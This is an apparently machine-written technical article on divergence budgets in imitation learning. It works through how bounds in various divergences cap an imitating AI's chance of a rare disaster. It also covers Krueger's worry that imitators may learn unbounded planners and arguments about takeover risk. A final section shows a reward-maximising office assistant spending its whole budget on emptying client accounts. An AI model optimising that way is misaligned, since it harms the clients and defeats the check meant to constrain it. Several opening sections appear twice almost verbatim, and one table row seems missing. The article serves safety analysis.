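# Divergence budgets: how closeness to a human demonstrator limits what an imitating AI can bring about, and how the limit loosens over long horizons

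## Imitators, demonstrators and the idea of a divergence budget

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by copying the choices of a demonstrator, usually a human or a group of humans. The trained system, called the imitator, then chooses actions in the demonstrator's place. Language models are the most familiar example. In the first stage of training they learn to predict text that people wrote, and a system that can predict a person's next word can also write it. Developers then usually train the model further to earn a reward, with a penalty for moving away from the first-stage model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, described all the leading language models of the time as trained this way.

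At each step, every imitator gives the possible actions slightly different probabilities than its demonstrator does. A divergence is a number that measures this difference, and a divergence budget is the largest total divergence, over a whole run, that a designer allows or a theorem guarantees. The budget matters for AI safety because limiting how differently a system acts from a human also limits what it can bring about. If a human would almost never cause some disaster, a close enough copy of that human will almost never cause it either. The main difficulty is determining how close the copy must be, particularly when it acts for a long time.

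### An assistant in an office

Suppose a firm employs a human to answer its mail, keep its records and pay its bills, then replaces the human with a software assistant. The assistant takes a sequence of T actions, where T is the horizon. An action might be a whole email, a payment or, for a language model, a single token (a word or a piece of one). After each action the assistant observes something, such as a reply or a bank balance. The history is everything it has done and observed so far. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history, and a trajectory is the complete sequence of actions and observations in one run. The human also has a policy, which is partly random, since the same person might answer the same letter differently on different days.

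An event is a set of histories that fit some description. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues give the example of all the histories after which the next action will probably send an email to the White House. In the office, the event of interest is a disaster, say the permanent loss of all the money the firm holds for its clients. The human would cause this disaster over T actions with probability one in a billion. We want to know the probability when the assistant acts instead.

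Measuring a probability near one in a billion by testing is impractical because it would take billions of runs, but probabilities this small still matter. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) point out in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that people tolerate mishaps with a one-in-ten chance but keep the chance of most truly devastating events below 1%. An increase from one in a billion to 1% should therefore worry us much more than an increase from 1% to 2%. If the human demonstrator almost never does something, there may be a very good reason.

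### The informal case for safety

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue without mathematics that imitation is probably safe. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had such control. A system that took control and then let everyone die would be a very poor imitation of a human on both counts and easy to tell apart from one, whereas an advanced imitator will probably imitate well. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with agents that plan over the long term to earn reward, which developers train to be as competent, rather than as human-like, as possible. Because the target of imitation is itself safe, they ask for a high degree of rigour from anyone who predicts a catastrophe, and they reject six arguments for that prediction.

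I expect the argument to hold up best in situations humans have actually been in. We have no record of what an ordinary person would do with a real opportunity to dominate everyone else, so an imitator in that position would have to extrapolate. One can reply that a system with roughly human abilities is unlikely to reach that position.

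## Imitators, demonstrators and the idea of a divergence budget

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by copying the choices of a demonstrator, usually a human or a group of humans. The trained system, called the imitator, then chooses actions in the demonstrator's place. Language models are the most familiar case. They first learn to predict text that people wrote, and a system that can predict a person's next word can also write it. Developers then usually train the model further to earn a reward, with a penalty for moving away from the first-stage model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) described all the leading language models of the time this way.

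No imitator copies its demonstrator perfectly. At each step, it assigns slightly different probabilities to the possible actions. A divergence is a number that measures this difference, and a divergence budget is an upper limit on the total divergence over a whole run, either set by a designer or guaranteed by a theorem. Such a budget matters for AI safety because limiting how differently a system acts from the demonstrator also limits what it can bring about. If a human would almost never cause some disaster, a close enough copy of that human will almost never cause it either. The main difficulty is determining how close is close enough, particularly when the copy acts for a long time.

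### An assistant in an office

Suppose a firm employs a human to answer its mail, keep its records and pay its bills, then replaces the human with a software assistant. The assistant takes a sequence of T actions, where T is the horizon. An action might be a whole email, a payment or, for a language model, a single token (a word or a piece of one). After each action the assistant observes something, such as a reply or a bank balance. The history is everything it has done and observed so far. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. A trajectory is the complete sequence of actions and observations in one run. The human also has a policy, which is partly random, since the same person might answer the same letter differently on different days.

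An event is a set of histories that fit some description. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues give the example of all histories after which the next action will probably send an email to the White House. In the office, the event is a disaster, such as the permanent loss of all the money the firm holds for its clients. The human would cause this disaster over T actions with a probability of one in a billion, and we want to know the probability when the assistant acts instead.

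Nobody could find this out by testing, because that would take billions of runs. Probabilities this small still deserve attention. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, point out that people tolerate a one-in-ten chance of a mishap but keep the chance of most truly devastating events below 1%. A rise in that chance from one in a billion to 1% should therefore cause much more concern than a rise from 1% to 2%.

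### The informal case for safety

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue without mathematics that imitation is probably safe. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, they note, and very few humans who had such control would accept human extinction. A system that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a human and easy to tell apart from one, whereas an advanced imitator will probably imitate well. They contrast imitators with agents that plan over the long term to earn reward, which developers train for competence rather than likeness to humans. Because the target of imitation is itself safe, Cohen and Hutter ask for a high degree of rigour from anyone who predicts that imitation will cause a catastrophe, and they reject six arguments that it will.

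The case is most convincing for situations that humans have been in. There is no record of what an ordinary person would do with a real opportunity to dominate everyone else, so an imitator in that position would have to extrapolate. One can answer that a system with roughly human abilities is unlikely to reach that position.

A larger gap is that "imitate well" doesn't specify how closely the assistant must match the human, or for how long. Colleagues who read a week of the assistant's email might be unable to tell it from the human's. The assistant could still have a one in ten thousand chance of causing the disaster, a hundred thousand times the human's, because a week of email would reveal neither probability. A difference too small to notice in one action can also add up over many actions.

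Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, describes one way a small imitation error might become serious. Human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible learner that prefers simple explanations should learn something like a planning process, though probably not exactly the right one. The human might plan only a limited number of steps ahead, or want only a limited amount of something, while the imitator learns a similar planner without those limits. Such a planner could have dangerous intermediate goals that the human never had. Krueger is unsure how much this matters, and allows that imitation errors may be relatively harmless and that designers could choose models that do not plan.

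Cohen and Hutter restate the worry as the claim that "do X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "do X as a human would", and they give two replies. First, a predictor has to account for all of its training data, and a theory in which people act like people in most contexts but like perfect optimisers in a few would be oddly complicated. Second, even very thorough human effort, such as agonising for hours over the wording of a paper, looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure of success. The data are therefore strong evidence against the unlimited planner.

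These replies are persuasive for a learner that has fully absorbed the data. They are weaker for a network partway through training, which might learn planning as a general skill before it learns the human limits on planning, and for cases where the limited and the unlimited planner have so far made the same predictions. The issue can be stated in terms of divergence without settling what goes on inside the imitator. A planner with the wrong limits can do extra harm through its actions only if, after some histories, the probabilities it gives those actions differ from the human's.

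### Two measures of difference

Suppose a large invoice arrives, and the only choices are to pay it at once or to hold it for review.

| | Pay at once | Hold for review |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Assistant | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Here it is 0.10.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares probabilities by their ratio. For two distributions P and Q it is

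KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)],

which is the average logarithm of the ratio when P makes the choices. The order matters. Reverse KL, or KL(imitator‖demonstrator), averages over what the imitator does:

0.20 ln(0.20/0.10) + 0.80 ln(0.80/0.90) ≈ 0.139 − 0.094 ≈ 0.044.

Forward KL, or KL(demonstrator‖imitator), averages over what the human does and is about 0.037 here. KL is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural and in bits when it has base 2. One bit is about 0.693 nats, so the reverse KL here is about 0.064 bits.

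Cohen, Bengio and colleagues interpret reverse KL as evidence. An observer may not know whether the human or the assistant is at the desk. An immediate payment gives the observer ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of evidence for the assistant, because the assistant pays immediately twice as often as the human. A hold gives 0.12 nats of evidence for the human. When the assistant is at the desk, the observer gains an average of 0.044 nats of evidence for the assistant per invoice.

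Ordinary imitation training reduces forward KL by using log-loss, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the imitator gave to the action the human took. On average this penalty equals the human's unpredictability plus the forward KL, and training can change only the forward KL. Safety arguments more often need reverse KL, because they concern what happens when the imitator acts. The two measures can differ enormously. If the human never paid at once and the assistant did so one time in ten, forward KL would be only 0.105 nats while reverse KL would be infinite. The measures can also differ sharply when an event is rare rather than impossible.

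### From actions to consequences

A trajectory contains actions and observations. The observations come from the environment, which includes the clients, colleagues, banks and computers that respond to what the assistant does. The theory assumes that the environment responds to a given action, after a given history, in the same way whoever took it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call such an environment fair, and remark that it is unclear what imitation accomplishes without fairness.

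Write aₜ for the action at step t, oₜ for the observation that follows and hₜ for the history before the action. The probability of a trajectory when the imitator acts is the product, over all T steps, of

imitator(aₜ | hₜ) × environment(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ).

When the human acts, the first factor changes and the second stays the same. Every environment factor cancels in the ratio of the two products, so only the actions contribute divergence. The assistant may well receive different replies than the human would have, but that is because it sent different emails, which the action terms already count.

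Fairness can fail in practice. A fraudster who knows that software reads the firm's mail might send messages that nobody would try on a person. Even an assistant with exactly the human's policy could then lose the clients' money more often than the human did.

The disaster may come months after the last action, through a chain of events that nobody could model. The data-processing inequality makes it unnecessary to model that chain. If the same process, however random, turns both actors' trajectories into consequences, then the consequences cannot diverge more than the trajectories do.

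For KL divergence the proof takes a few lines. Let X be the trajectory and Y the consequence, and write KL(X) for the divergence between the distributions of X under the two actors. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the divergence of a pair splits into the divergence of one member plus the average divergence of the other given the first. This is the chain rule, and it works in either order:

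KL(X, Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y given X)

KL(X, Y) = KL(Y) + KL(X given Y).

The same process leads from X to Y in both cases, so KL(Y given X) is zero. KL divergence is never negative, so KL(X given Y) is at least zero. Therefore KL(Y) ≤ KL(X).

The Indian Institute of Science's *Lecture-19* gives this proof and extends the inequality to a wide family of divergences that includes total variation. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* applies the inequality to a single event by letting Y indicate whether the event happened. One bound on the assistant's trajectories therefore covers every disaster, including the loss of the clients' money and disasters nobody has thought of.

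The invoice example illustrates the inequality. Suppose paying immediately leads to a loss one time in a hundred and holding the invoice never does. The assistant then causes a loss with probability 0.002 and the human with probability 0.001. The reverse KL between these outcomes is about 0.0004 nats, roughly a hundredth of the 0.044 nats between the actions, even though the assistant is twice as likely to cause a loss.

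The trajectory has to include every route by which the assistant affects the world. In principle, a computation might affect its surroundings through physical side channels that are not on any list of actions. Cohen and Hutter accept this possibility but think such effects are very unlikely to arise by accident, because engineers go to great lengths to make hardware follow its specification.

### A limit per step and a limit per run

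A divergence budget can be a constraint that a designer imposes, like the penalty used in training language models, or a proven property of a learning method. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, for instance, prove a limit on reverse KL that grows more slowly than the number of steps. In either case, it matters whether the limit applies to each step or to the whole trajectory.

*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) considers responses of 4,096 tokens in which no token has a KL divergence above 0.0001 nats. A response that reached this limit at every token would have a total divergence of 0.41 nats. A per-step limit thus implies a whole-trajectory budget T times as large over a horizon of T steps.

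A small total divergence does not guarantee a small difference at every step. Li and colleagues show this with two policies that agree everywhere except after one history, where they differ by 1 nat. If that history occurs with probability p, the total divergence is p nats, which can be arbitrarily small. Krueger's planner might be like this, behaving like a human almost everywhere but quite differently in a rare situation.

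Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use the phrase "divergence budget" for a related problem. They compare a language model under training with the version that generated its training responses. Their aim is to keep training stable, and no human demonstrator is involved. They object that a uniform limit per token allows the full divergence at every token, however far the text has already drifted. Their method therefore adds a cap on the weighted average divergence of everything generated so far, so large early differences leave less room for later ones. It also sets tighter limits on early tokens, because these influence all the text that follows. A cap on an average still lets the total divergence rise with the length of the response.

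Cohen, Bengio and colleagues consider a constraint that keeps the expected sum of per-step KL divergences over the system's whole lifetime below a fixed number. Records of the human at work are not enough to check this constraint. Reverse KL averages over the histories that the imitator reaches, so someone has to know what the human would have done in those histories. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) notes the same requirement for a bound that covers total variation.

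A fixed total is also very strict over a long horizon. One nat spread evenly over a million actions leaves a millionth of a nat for each. If every action were a decision about an invoice like the one above, the assistant could only raise the probability of paying at once from the human's 0.10 to about 0.1004.

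## What each divergence measure says about a rare event

The human in the office would lose the clients' money with probability q = one in a billion. The assistant, acting in the human's place, would lose it with probability p. If a divergence budget covers the assistant's whole trajectory, the largest possible p depends heavily on which divergence the budget limits. A budget of 1 keeps p below three in a billion under one measure but lets it reach 63% under another.

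### Reducing a trajectory to a yes or no

Every trajectory either contains the disaster or does not. By the data-processing inequality, the AI's and the demonstrator's distributions over this yes-or-no outcome diverge no more than their distributions over trajectories. If the disaster has probability p under the AI and q under the demonstrator, the bound on p is therefore the largest value that keeps the divergence between (p, 1 − p) and (q, 1 − q) within the budget. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) uses this reduction to derive bounds for several divergences.

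An imitator can reach these limits if the disaster depends only on its actions. One such imitator acts, with probability p, as the human does in the runs that end in disaster, and otherwise as the human does in the other runs. This multiplies the probability of every disastrous trajectory by p/q and of every other trajectory by (1 − p)/(1 − q). The divergence between its trajectories and the human's then equals the divergence between their yes-or-no outcomes. If the disaster also depends on events the imitator cannot control, such as a bank's computer failing at the wrong moment, the true maximum may be lower.

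### Total variation and max-divergence

By definition, a total variation budget of δ gives p ≤ q + δ, so the allowance is the same for rare and common events. With δ = 0.01, the assistant might pay invoices immediately 11% of the time where the human did so 10% of the time, which hardly matters. But it might instead lose the clients' money 1% of the time, ten million times as often as the human.

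Max-divergence limits ratios. Under a budget of D, the imitator makes no trajectory more than e^D times as likely as the demonstrator does. Adding up all the trajectories that contain the disaster preserves this factor, so

p ≤ e^D × q.

A budget of 0.1 lets the probability of any event rise by at most about 11% of its original value. Research on data privacy relies on the same guarantee. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) explains that an algorithm is ε-differentially private if changing one record in its data never makes the max-divergence between its outputs exceed ε.

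### Reverse KL

For a reverse KL budget of K, the two-outcome condition is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ K.

Splitting the logarithms turns this into

p ln(1/q) + (1 − p) ln[1/(1 − q)] − h(p) ≤ K,

where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p. The second term is never negative and h(p) never exceeds ln 2. Dropping the one and replacing the other gives the bound that Gerchinovitz and colleagues describe as the most classical:

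p ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/q).

When q is one in a billion, ln(1/q) is about 20.7, so a budget of 1 nat gives p ≤ 8.2%.

The exact limit is lower. No formula solves the original condition for p, but a computer can solve it numerically, as *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out. When p is above q, the divergence rises steadily with p, so the computer can find the limit by repeatedly narrowing a range of guesses. Raising the probability of disaster to 5% gives a divergence of 0.84 nats, and raising it to 7% gives 1.20 nats. The exact limit for a budget of 1 nat is 5.9%. The simple formula is inaccurate for small budgets (at 0.1 nats it gives 3.8%, while the exact limit is 0.68%) but almost exact at 10 nats, where both give about 52%.

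These percentages are surprisingly high for an event that the human would cause once in a billion runs. They can be this high because KL divergence is an average. In the imitator that causes the disaster 5.9% of the time, a disastrous run has a log-ratio of 17.9 nats, but such runs are uncommon enough to add only 1.06 nats to the average. The other runs contribute about −0.06.

Smaller increases require even less divergence. Raising the disaster's probability from one in a billion to one in a million takes about six millionths of a nat. If reverse KL alone is to keep the probability at or below one in a million, the budget for the whole trajectory must therefore be that small.

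Lowering q, the human's probability of the disaster, reduces the maximum p only slowly, because the limit depends on the logarithm of q. If q were one in a billion billion, a budget of 1 nat would still allow the AI a 2.7% probability of disaster. Lowering that maximum to 1% with the same budget would require a q of about one in 10^46.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that a KL constraint keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the reference policy. The arithmetic supports this for budgets well below 1 nat, or for outcomes that are nearly impossible under the reference policy, but not for one-in-a-billion events with a budget of several nats.

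### Forward KL

Forward KL swaps the two distributions:

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] ≤ K.

The disaster now appears in a term weighted by q. For a one-in-a-billion event this term is negligible, and what remains is −ln(1 − p) ≤ K, or

p ≤ 1 − e^(−K), approximately.

When the human is very unlikely to cause a disaster, forward KL hardly depends on the human's exact probability of causing it. It depends on how much probability the imitator takes away from everything else, and moving 10% to a disaster raises it by practically the same amount as moving 10% to a harmless action that the human also never takes. A budget of 0.1 nats permits a 9.5% chance of disaster whether the human's chance was one in a billion or zero.

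### Chi-squared divergence

A budget can also penalise large ratios more steeply than KL does. For an imitator P and a demonstrator Q, the chi-squared divergence is

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ [P(x) − Q(x)]² / Q(x).

This is the average, when the demonstrator acts, of the squared difference between the ratio P/Q and 1. For two outcomes it equals (p − q)² / [q(1 − q)]. A budget of C therefore gives

p ≤ q + √(C × q).

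Because of the square root, if the human's probability of a rare event falls by a factor of a hundred, the imitator's limit falls by about a factor of ten, whereas under reverse KL it would barely change.

### The measures compared

The table lists the largest probability an imitator can assign to the disaster when the demonstrator's probability is 10⁻⁹. The reverse KL figures are exact solutions of the two-outcome condition.

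| Measure | Budget 0.1 | Budget 1 | Budget 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 10% | 100% | cannot exceed 1 |
| Forward KL | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| Reverse KL | 0.68% | 5.9% | 52% |
| Chi-squared | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Max-divergence | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

The same number in different rows does not mean the same degree of closeness. The earlier imitator, which causes the disaster 5.9% of the time and otherwise copies the human, has a total variation from the human of 0.059, a forward KL of 0.061 nats, a reverse KL of 1 nat, a max-divergence of 17.9 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about 3.5 million. A chi-squared budget of 1 is therefore much harder to meet than a reverse KL budget of 1, which is why it protects so much better.

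### Why the direction of KL matters

As with the invoices, reverse KL becomes infinite if the imitator has any chance of doing something the demonstrator would never do, so any finite reverse KL budget rules such actions out. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda conclude from the bound they prove for their own imitator that it would not cause any event the demonstrator would never cause, though the demonstrator might cause events that the imitator would not. A finite forward KL budget, by contrast, requires the imitator to keep some probability on everything the demonstrator might do, but allows it to add actions of its own.

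The prohibition is weaker in practice, because a human who would never knowingly wire the clients' money to a stranger could still do it through a slip or a misread account number. The true probability is then small but positive, so the logarithmic bound applies instead of the absolute one. A language model also normally gives every possible token a positive probability. If the human's probability for some token were zero, the model's reverse KL from the human would be infinite, however good the imitation was otherwise.

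Reverse KL can also be low when the assistant omits something the human does only rarely. Suppose the human has a 1% chance in each run of phoning a client to confirm an odd payment. An assistant that never phones but otherwise behaves identically has a reverse KL of only 0.01 nats, although its forward KL is infinite. A low reverse KL is therefore good evidence that the assistant does little that the human wouldn't, but weak evidence that it keeps the human's occasional precautions.

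### What log-loss training controls

Ordinary imitation training uses a log-loss penalty, which aims to reduce forward KL, the weaker direction. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues note that when training succeeds, a small forward KL is typically all one can expect.

Log-loss on recorded human runs barely penalizes an imitator for rare disasters. Suppose an imitator copies the human perfectly except that it causes the disaster once in 100,000 runs, while the human never does. Its log-loss on each recorded run is higher than a perfect copy's by −ln(1 − 0.00001), or about 0.00001 nats. Over 10,000 recorded runs the difference adds up to about 0.1 nats, which is hardly enough to tell the two imitators apart, and none of those runs contains the disaster.

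Log-loss training nevertheless gives a guarantee about whole trajectories. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses this guarantee for an imitator that chooses among a finite set of candidate policies, one of which is the demonstrator's. The log-losses of the actions in a run add up to minus the logarithm of the product of their probabilities. The trajectory's probability is that product multiplied by the environment's probabilities, which are the same for every candidate. The candidate with the lowest total log-loss therefore makes the recorded trajectories most probable, and statisticians have long known how quickly such maximum-likelihood estimates improve with data.

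The guarantee uses the squared Hellinger distance,

H²(P, Q) = Σ [√P(x) − √Q(x)]²,

which lies between 0 and 2 and has the same value in both directions. (Some sources halve it.) With N candidates and n recorded runs, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, restate the result as follows: with probability at least 1 − ε, H² is at most a constant times ln(N/ε)/n.

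Because the distance is symmetric, this covers the imitator's own behaviour and not only the runs that the human produced. For a very rare event, however, the two-outcome calculation gives

p ≤ H² × (1 − H²/4), approximately,

which is close to H² itself when H² is small. Suppose a firm has a million recorded runs and ln(N/ε) is 100. The guarantee then limits the disaster to something of the order of one in ten thousand, about a hundred thousand times the human's probability. To reach one in a billion by this route, the firm would need roughly a hundred billion recorded runs.

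None of this predicts that a trained assistant would steal once in ten thousand runs. The way a network generalises may well make theft far less likely than the data alone require, but the guarantee does not establish that it does.

A general conversion formula also can't turn a bound in a weak measure into a useful reverse KL bound. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) shows that if every outcome has probability at least η under the demonstrator, reverse KL is at most (2/η) times the squared total variation. But for whole trajectories, η is too small for this bound to be useful. If a run consists of 100 actions and the human gives each action a probability of at most one half, the run's probability is below 10⁻³⁰, so 2/η is more than 10³⁰.

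### Covering every habit or picking one

The two directions of KL also produce different imitators when exact copying is impossible. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues showed this in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019), using demonstrators that had two good ways of doing a task. In one example, an expert driver passes an obstacle on the left or the right equally often, but the imitator can only produce steering angles that follow a bell curve of fixed width. Training on forward KL centres the curve between left and right, so the imitator drives into the obstacle. This is called mode-covering behaviour, because the imitator spreads out to cover all the common choices, along with the gap between them. Training on reverse KL leads to mode-seeking behaviour, in which the imitator settles on one side and passes safely.

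Their smallest experiment allows an exact calculation. An expert chooses action a or b with equal probability and never chooses c. The imitator must be one of three policies: always a, always b, or a mixture that gives a and b a small probability each and c the rest. For example, the mixture could put 10% on a, 10% on b and 80% on c.

| Imitator | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Always a | 0.69 | infinite |
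| Mixture, 80% on c | infinite | 1.61 |

Forward KL selects the mixture, although 80% of the time the mixture does something the expert never does. This is the worst case under the rare-event formula, since 1 − e^(−1.61) is 0.80. Reverse KL selects a policy that always takes one of the expert's two actions.

Ke and colleagues found the same pattern in a three-by-three grid with an undesirable square in the middle. They listed every available policy and calculated its divergence from an expert that went round the square on either side. The best policy under reverse KL kept to one side, while the best under forward KL went through the undesirable square. They got similar results when they trained policies step by step instead. Their larger tests, with simulated walking robots, provide little evidence on this question because the demonstrations came from a trained policy with only one way of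 moving.

These results depend on imitators too simple to represent what the expert did. A modern language model can put half its probability on "left" and half on "right", and an exact copy of the expert has zero divergence under both forward and reverse KL. The choice between them still matters when the copy is inexact, because forward KL penalises additions to the demonstrator's behaviour less than omissions, and reverse KL does the opposite.

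### Pinsker's inequality

Many safety arguments convert a KL bound into a total variation bound with Pinsker's inequality:

total variation ≤ √(K/2).

It holds for KL in either direction. It becomes uninformative once K reaches 2 nats, because total variation can never exceed 1 anyway. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality for larger values:

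total variation ≤ √(1 − e^(−K)).

This stays below 1 for every finite K, so there is always some overlap between the two distributions.

Pinsker's inequality works well for common events. If the human does something half the time, a budget of 0.01 nats lets the imitator do it at most 57.1% of the time, and Pinsker's inequality gives the same rounded figure. For rare events, its limit is much looser than the exact one from reverse KL. With a budget of 1 nat, it allows the probability of the one-in-a-billion disaster to reach 71%, twelve times the exact limit of 5.9%. Any inequality that has to hold for every event at once, including those with probabilities near one half, has this weakness.

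Gerchinovitz and colleagues give a refined version that takes the event's probability into account:

p ≤ q + √(K / max{ln(1/q), 2}).

For the disaster and a budget of 1 nat, the refined version gives 22%, well below Pinsker's 71% but still well above the 8.2% from the simple logarithmic formula. The refined version is tighter than that formula when the budget is very small. At 0.01 nats it gives 2.2%, against 3.4% from the formula and an exact value of 0.08%. There is little reason to use any of these approximations for a specific event, because they can be far from the exact limit, which a computer can find in a fraction of a second.

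### The Rényi family

Most of the ratio-based measures above belong to one family. For a positive order α other than 1, the Rényi divergence is

D_α(P‖Q) = [1/(α − 1)] ln Σ P(x)^α Q(x)^(1−α).

Raising the order gives more weight to outcomes that P makes much likelier than Q does. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, set out how the familiar measures fit in. Order 1/2 is a function of the Hellinger distance, the limit at order 1 is KL divergence, order 2 equals ln(1 + χ²), and the limit at infinity is max-divergence. The divergence never falls as the order rises, and this gives the chain

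H² ≤ D_(1/2) ≤ KL ≤ D_2 ≤ χ².

With the imitator as P, a bound on any member of the chain is therefore also a bound on every member to its left.

For orders above 1 there is a direct conversion to event probabilities, which *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) calls probability preservation:

p ≤ (e^D × q)^((α−1)/α).

The proof in *Private and Federated Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024) applies Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on a sum of products, once. It factors each disastrous trajectory's probability under the imitator, P, into P/Q^((α−1)/α) and Q^((α−1)/α). Hölder's inequality then bounds the sum of these products by the product of two factors. The first depends only on the Rényi divergence, and the second is q^((α−1)/α).

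The following limits apply to the one-in-a-billion disaster when the divergence of the stated order is 1 nat.

| Order | Largest probability from the formula |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 0.14% |
| 2 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Infinity | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ |

Near order 1 the formula is loose. A divergence of 1 nat at order 1.1 implies a reverse KL of at most 1 nat, which by itself limits the disaster's probability to 5.9%. At higher orders the protection improves quickly, and a designer who cannot achieve a max-divergence bound could still gain a great deal from a bound of order 2.

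Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019) explain in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* why bounding a rare event's probability requires the higher orders. KL divergence fixes only the mean of the log-ratio between two distributions, but the bound requires control over the log-ratio's whole distribution, particularly its upper tail. Rényi divergences provide that control. Birrell and colleagues also caution that strict limits on the ratio are untenable in many applications, because they require one distribution's tail to shrink at least as fast as the other's.

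How much the order matters depends on how unevenly the imitator changes the demonstrator's probabilities. Suppose an imitator produces only some of the human's possible runs, which together have a probability of one tenth under the human, and keeps their relative frequencies. Each of those runs becomes ten times as likely, and the others never occur. Van Erven and Harremoës show that the Rényi divergence is then the same at every order, here ln 10 or 2.3 nats. The disaster can therefore become at most ten times as likely. Someone who knew only that the reverse KL was 2.3 nats would have to allow for a 13% chance of disaster. How evenly a real imitator changes the probabilities depends partly on whether anything in its training rewards concentrating the change on particular outcomes.

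### Measuring, training and protecting

Records of human work are most informative about forward KL. The human's unpredictability adds equally to every imitator's average log-loss, so comparing two imitators' log-loss on the same fresh records shows which has the lower forward KL. The absolute value is harder to find because nobody knows exactly how unpredictable the human is. Reverse KL is even harder to estimate. Ke and colleagues point out that, without assumptions about the expert, no finite set of samples can give a finite upper bound on it, because samples cannot establish that the expert would ever take a given action. Birrell and colleagues had a similar problem with a data set of 124 battery failures, which contains very few of the unusually early or late failures that matter most.

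Which divergences developers can reduce in training depends mainly on whether they have the demonstrator's probabilities. They do if the demonstrator is another language model. In on-policy distillation, which Sriraman and colleagues study, a student model writes text and a teacher model supplies its own probabilities for the same positions. Developers can then reduce KL in either direction on the histories the student reaches. At each position they can sum the divergence over every possible next token, so a dangerous token counts even if the student never chooses it. A human demonstrator cannot supply these probabilities, and can at best say what they would do next, one choice at a time.

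Total variation and Hellinger distance are useful for comparing average performance. If every run is scored between 0 and R, a total variation of δ can change the average score by at most R × δ. This bound is enough to show that an assistant answers mail about as well as the person it replaced, but some outcomes are so bad that no reasonable R covers them. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say this is why they bound the probabilities of unlikely events directly.

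For those outcomes, a reverse KL budget is useful if it is a small fraction of a nat, or if the demonstrator's probability is zero or close to it. Chi-squared and high-order Rényi budgets protect against a wider range of disasters, but only max-divergence keeps every event within a fixed factor of its probability under the demonstrator. Testing cannot establish a max-divergence bound, because a single unsampled trajectory with a large probability ratio would break it. The bound has to follow from how the system chooses its actions.

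## How an optimiser spends the budget it is given

The limits in the previous section are worst cases, which an imitator reaches only if it uses all of its divergence to make the disaster more likely. An optimiser, a system that maximises some objective, will do this whenever the disaster scores much better than every other outcome.

Suppose the firm now trains its assistant to maximise the balance of its own account at the end of a run, subject to a divergence budget. Moving all the clients' money into the firm's account gives the highest score. Suppose also that the firm knows the human's policy exactly, so the budget measures distance from the real demonstrator. Q(x) is the probability of trajectory x when the human acts, P(x) is its probability when the assistant acts, and U(x) is its score.

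### Total variation

Cohen and colleagues proved in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an optimiser with a total variation budget uses all of it to make the highest-scoring behaviour more likely. If the best policy within the budget gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, that action must be optimal for the objective.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best policy within the budget gives a suboptimal action more probability than the demonstrator does. Moving a small amount of that excess probability to an optimal action raises the expected score. It does not increase the total variation, because the removal brings the policy closer to the demonstrator by at least as much as the addition moves it away. The original policy was therefore not the best one within the budget.

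With a budget of 0.01, the assistant replaces the lowest-scoring 1% of the human's runs with runs in which it empties the client accounts. In the other 99%, it acts as the human would. The human's honesty doesn't prevent this, because the theorem holds however trustworthy the human is.

### Reverse KL

Developers usually apply reverse KL as a penalty with some weight β, so the assistant maximises

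Σ P(x) U(x) − β KL(P‖Q).

Define a new distribution by multiplying each of the human's probabilities by an exponential of the score:

P\*(x) = Q(x) e^(U(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for U(x) and substituting it into the objective gives

β ln Z − β KL(P‖P\*).

The first term does not depend on P, and the second is largest when P equals P\*, so the optimal policy is P\*, the exponentially reweighted demonstrator. A fixed budget leads to the same formula, with β set so that the divergence equals the budget. The formula is exact when the assistant's choices alone determine the run, as when a language model writes a text.

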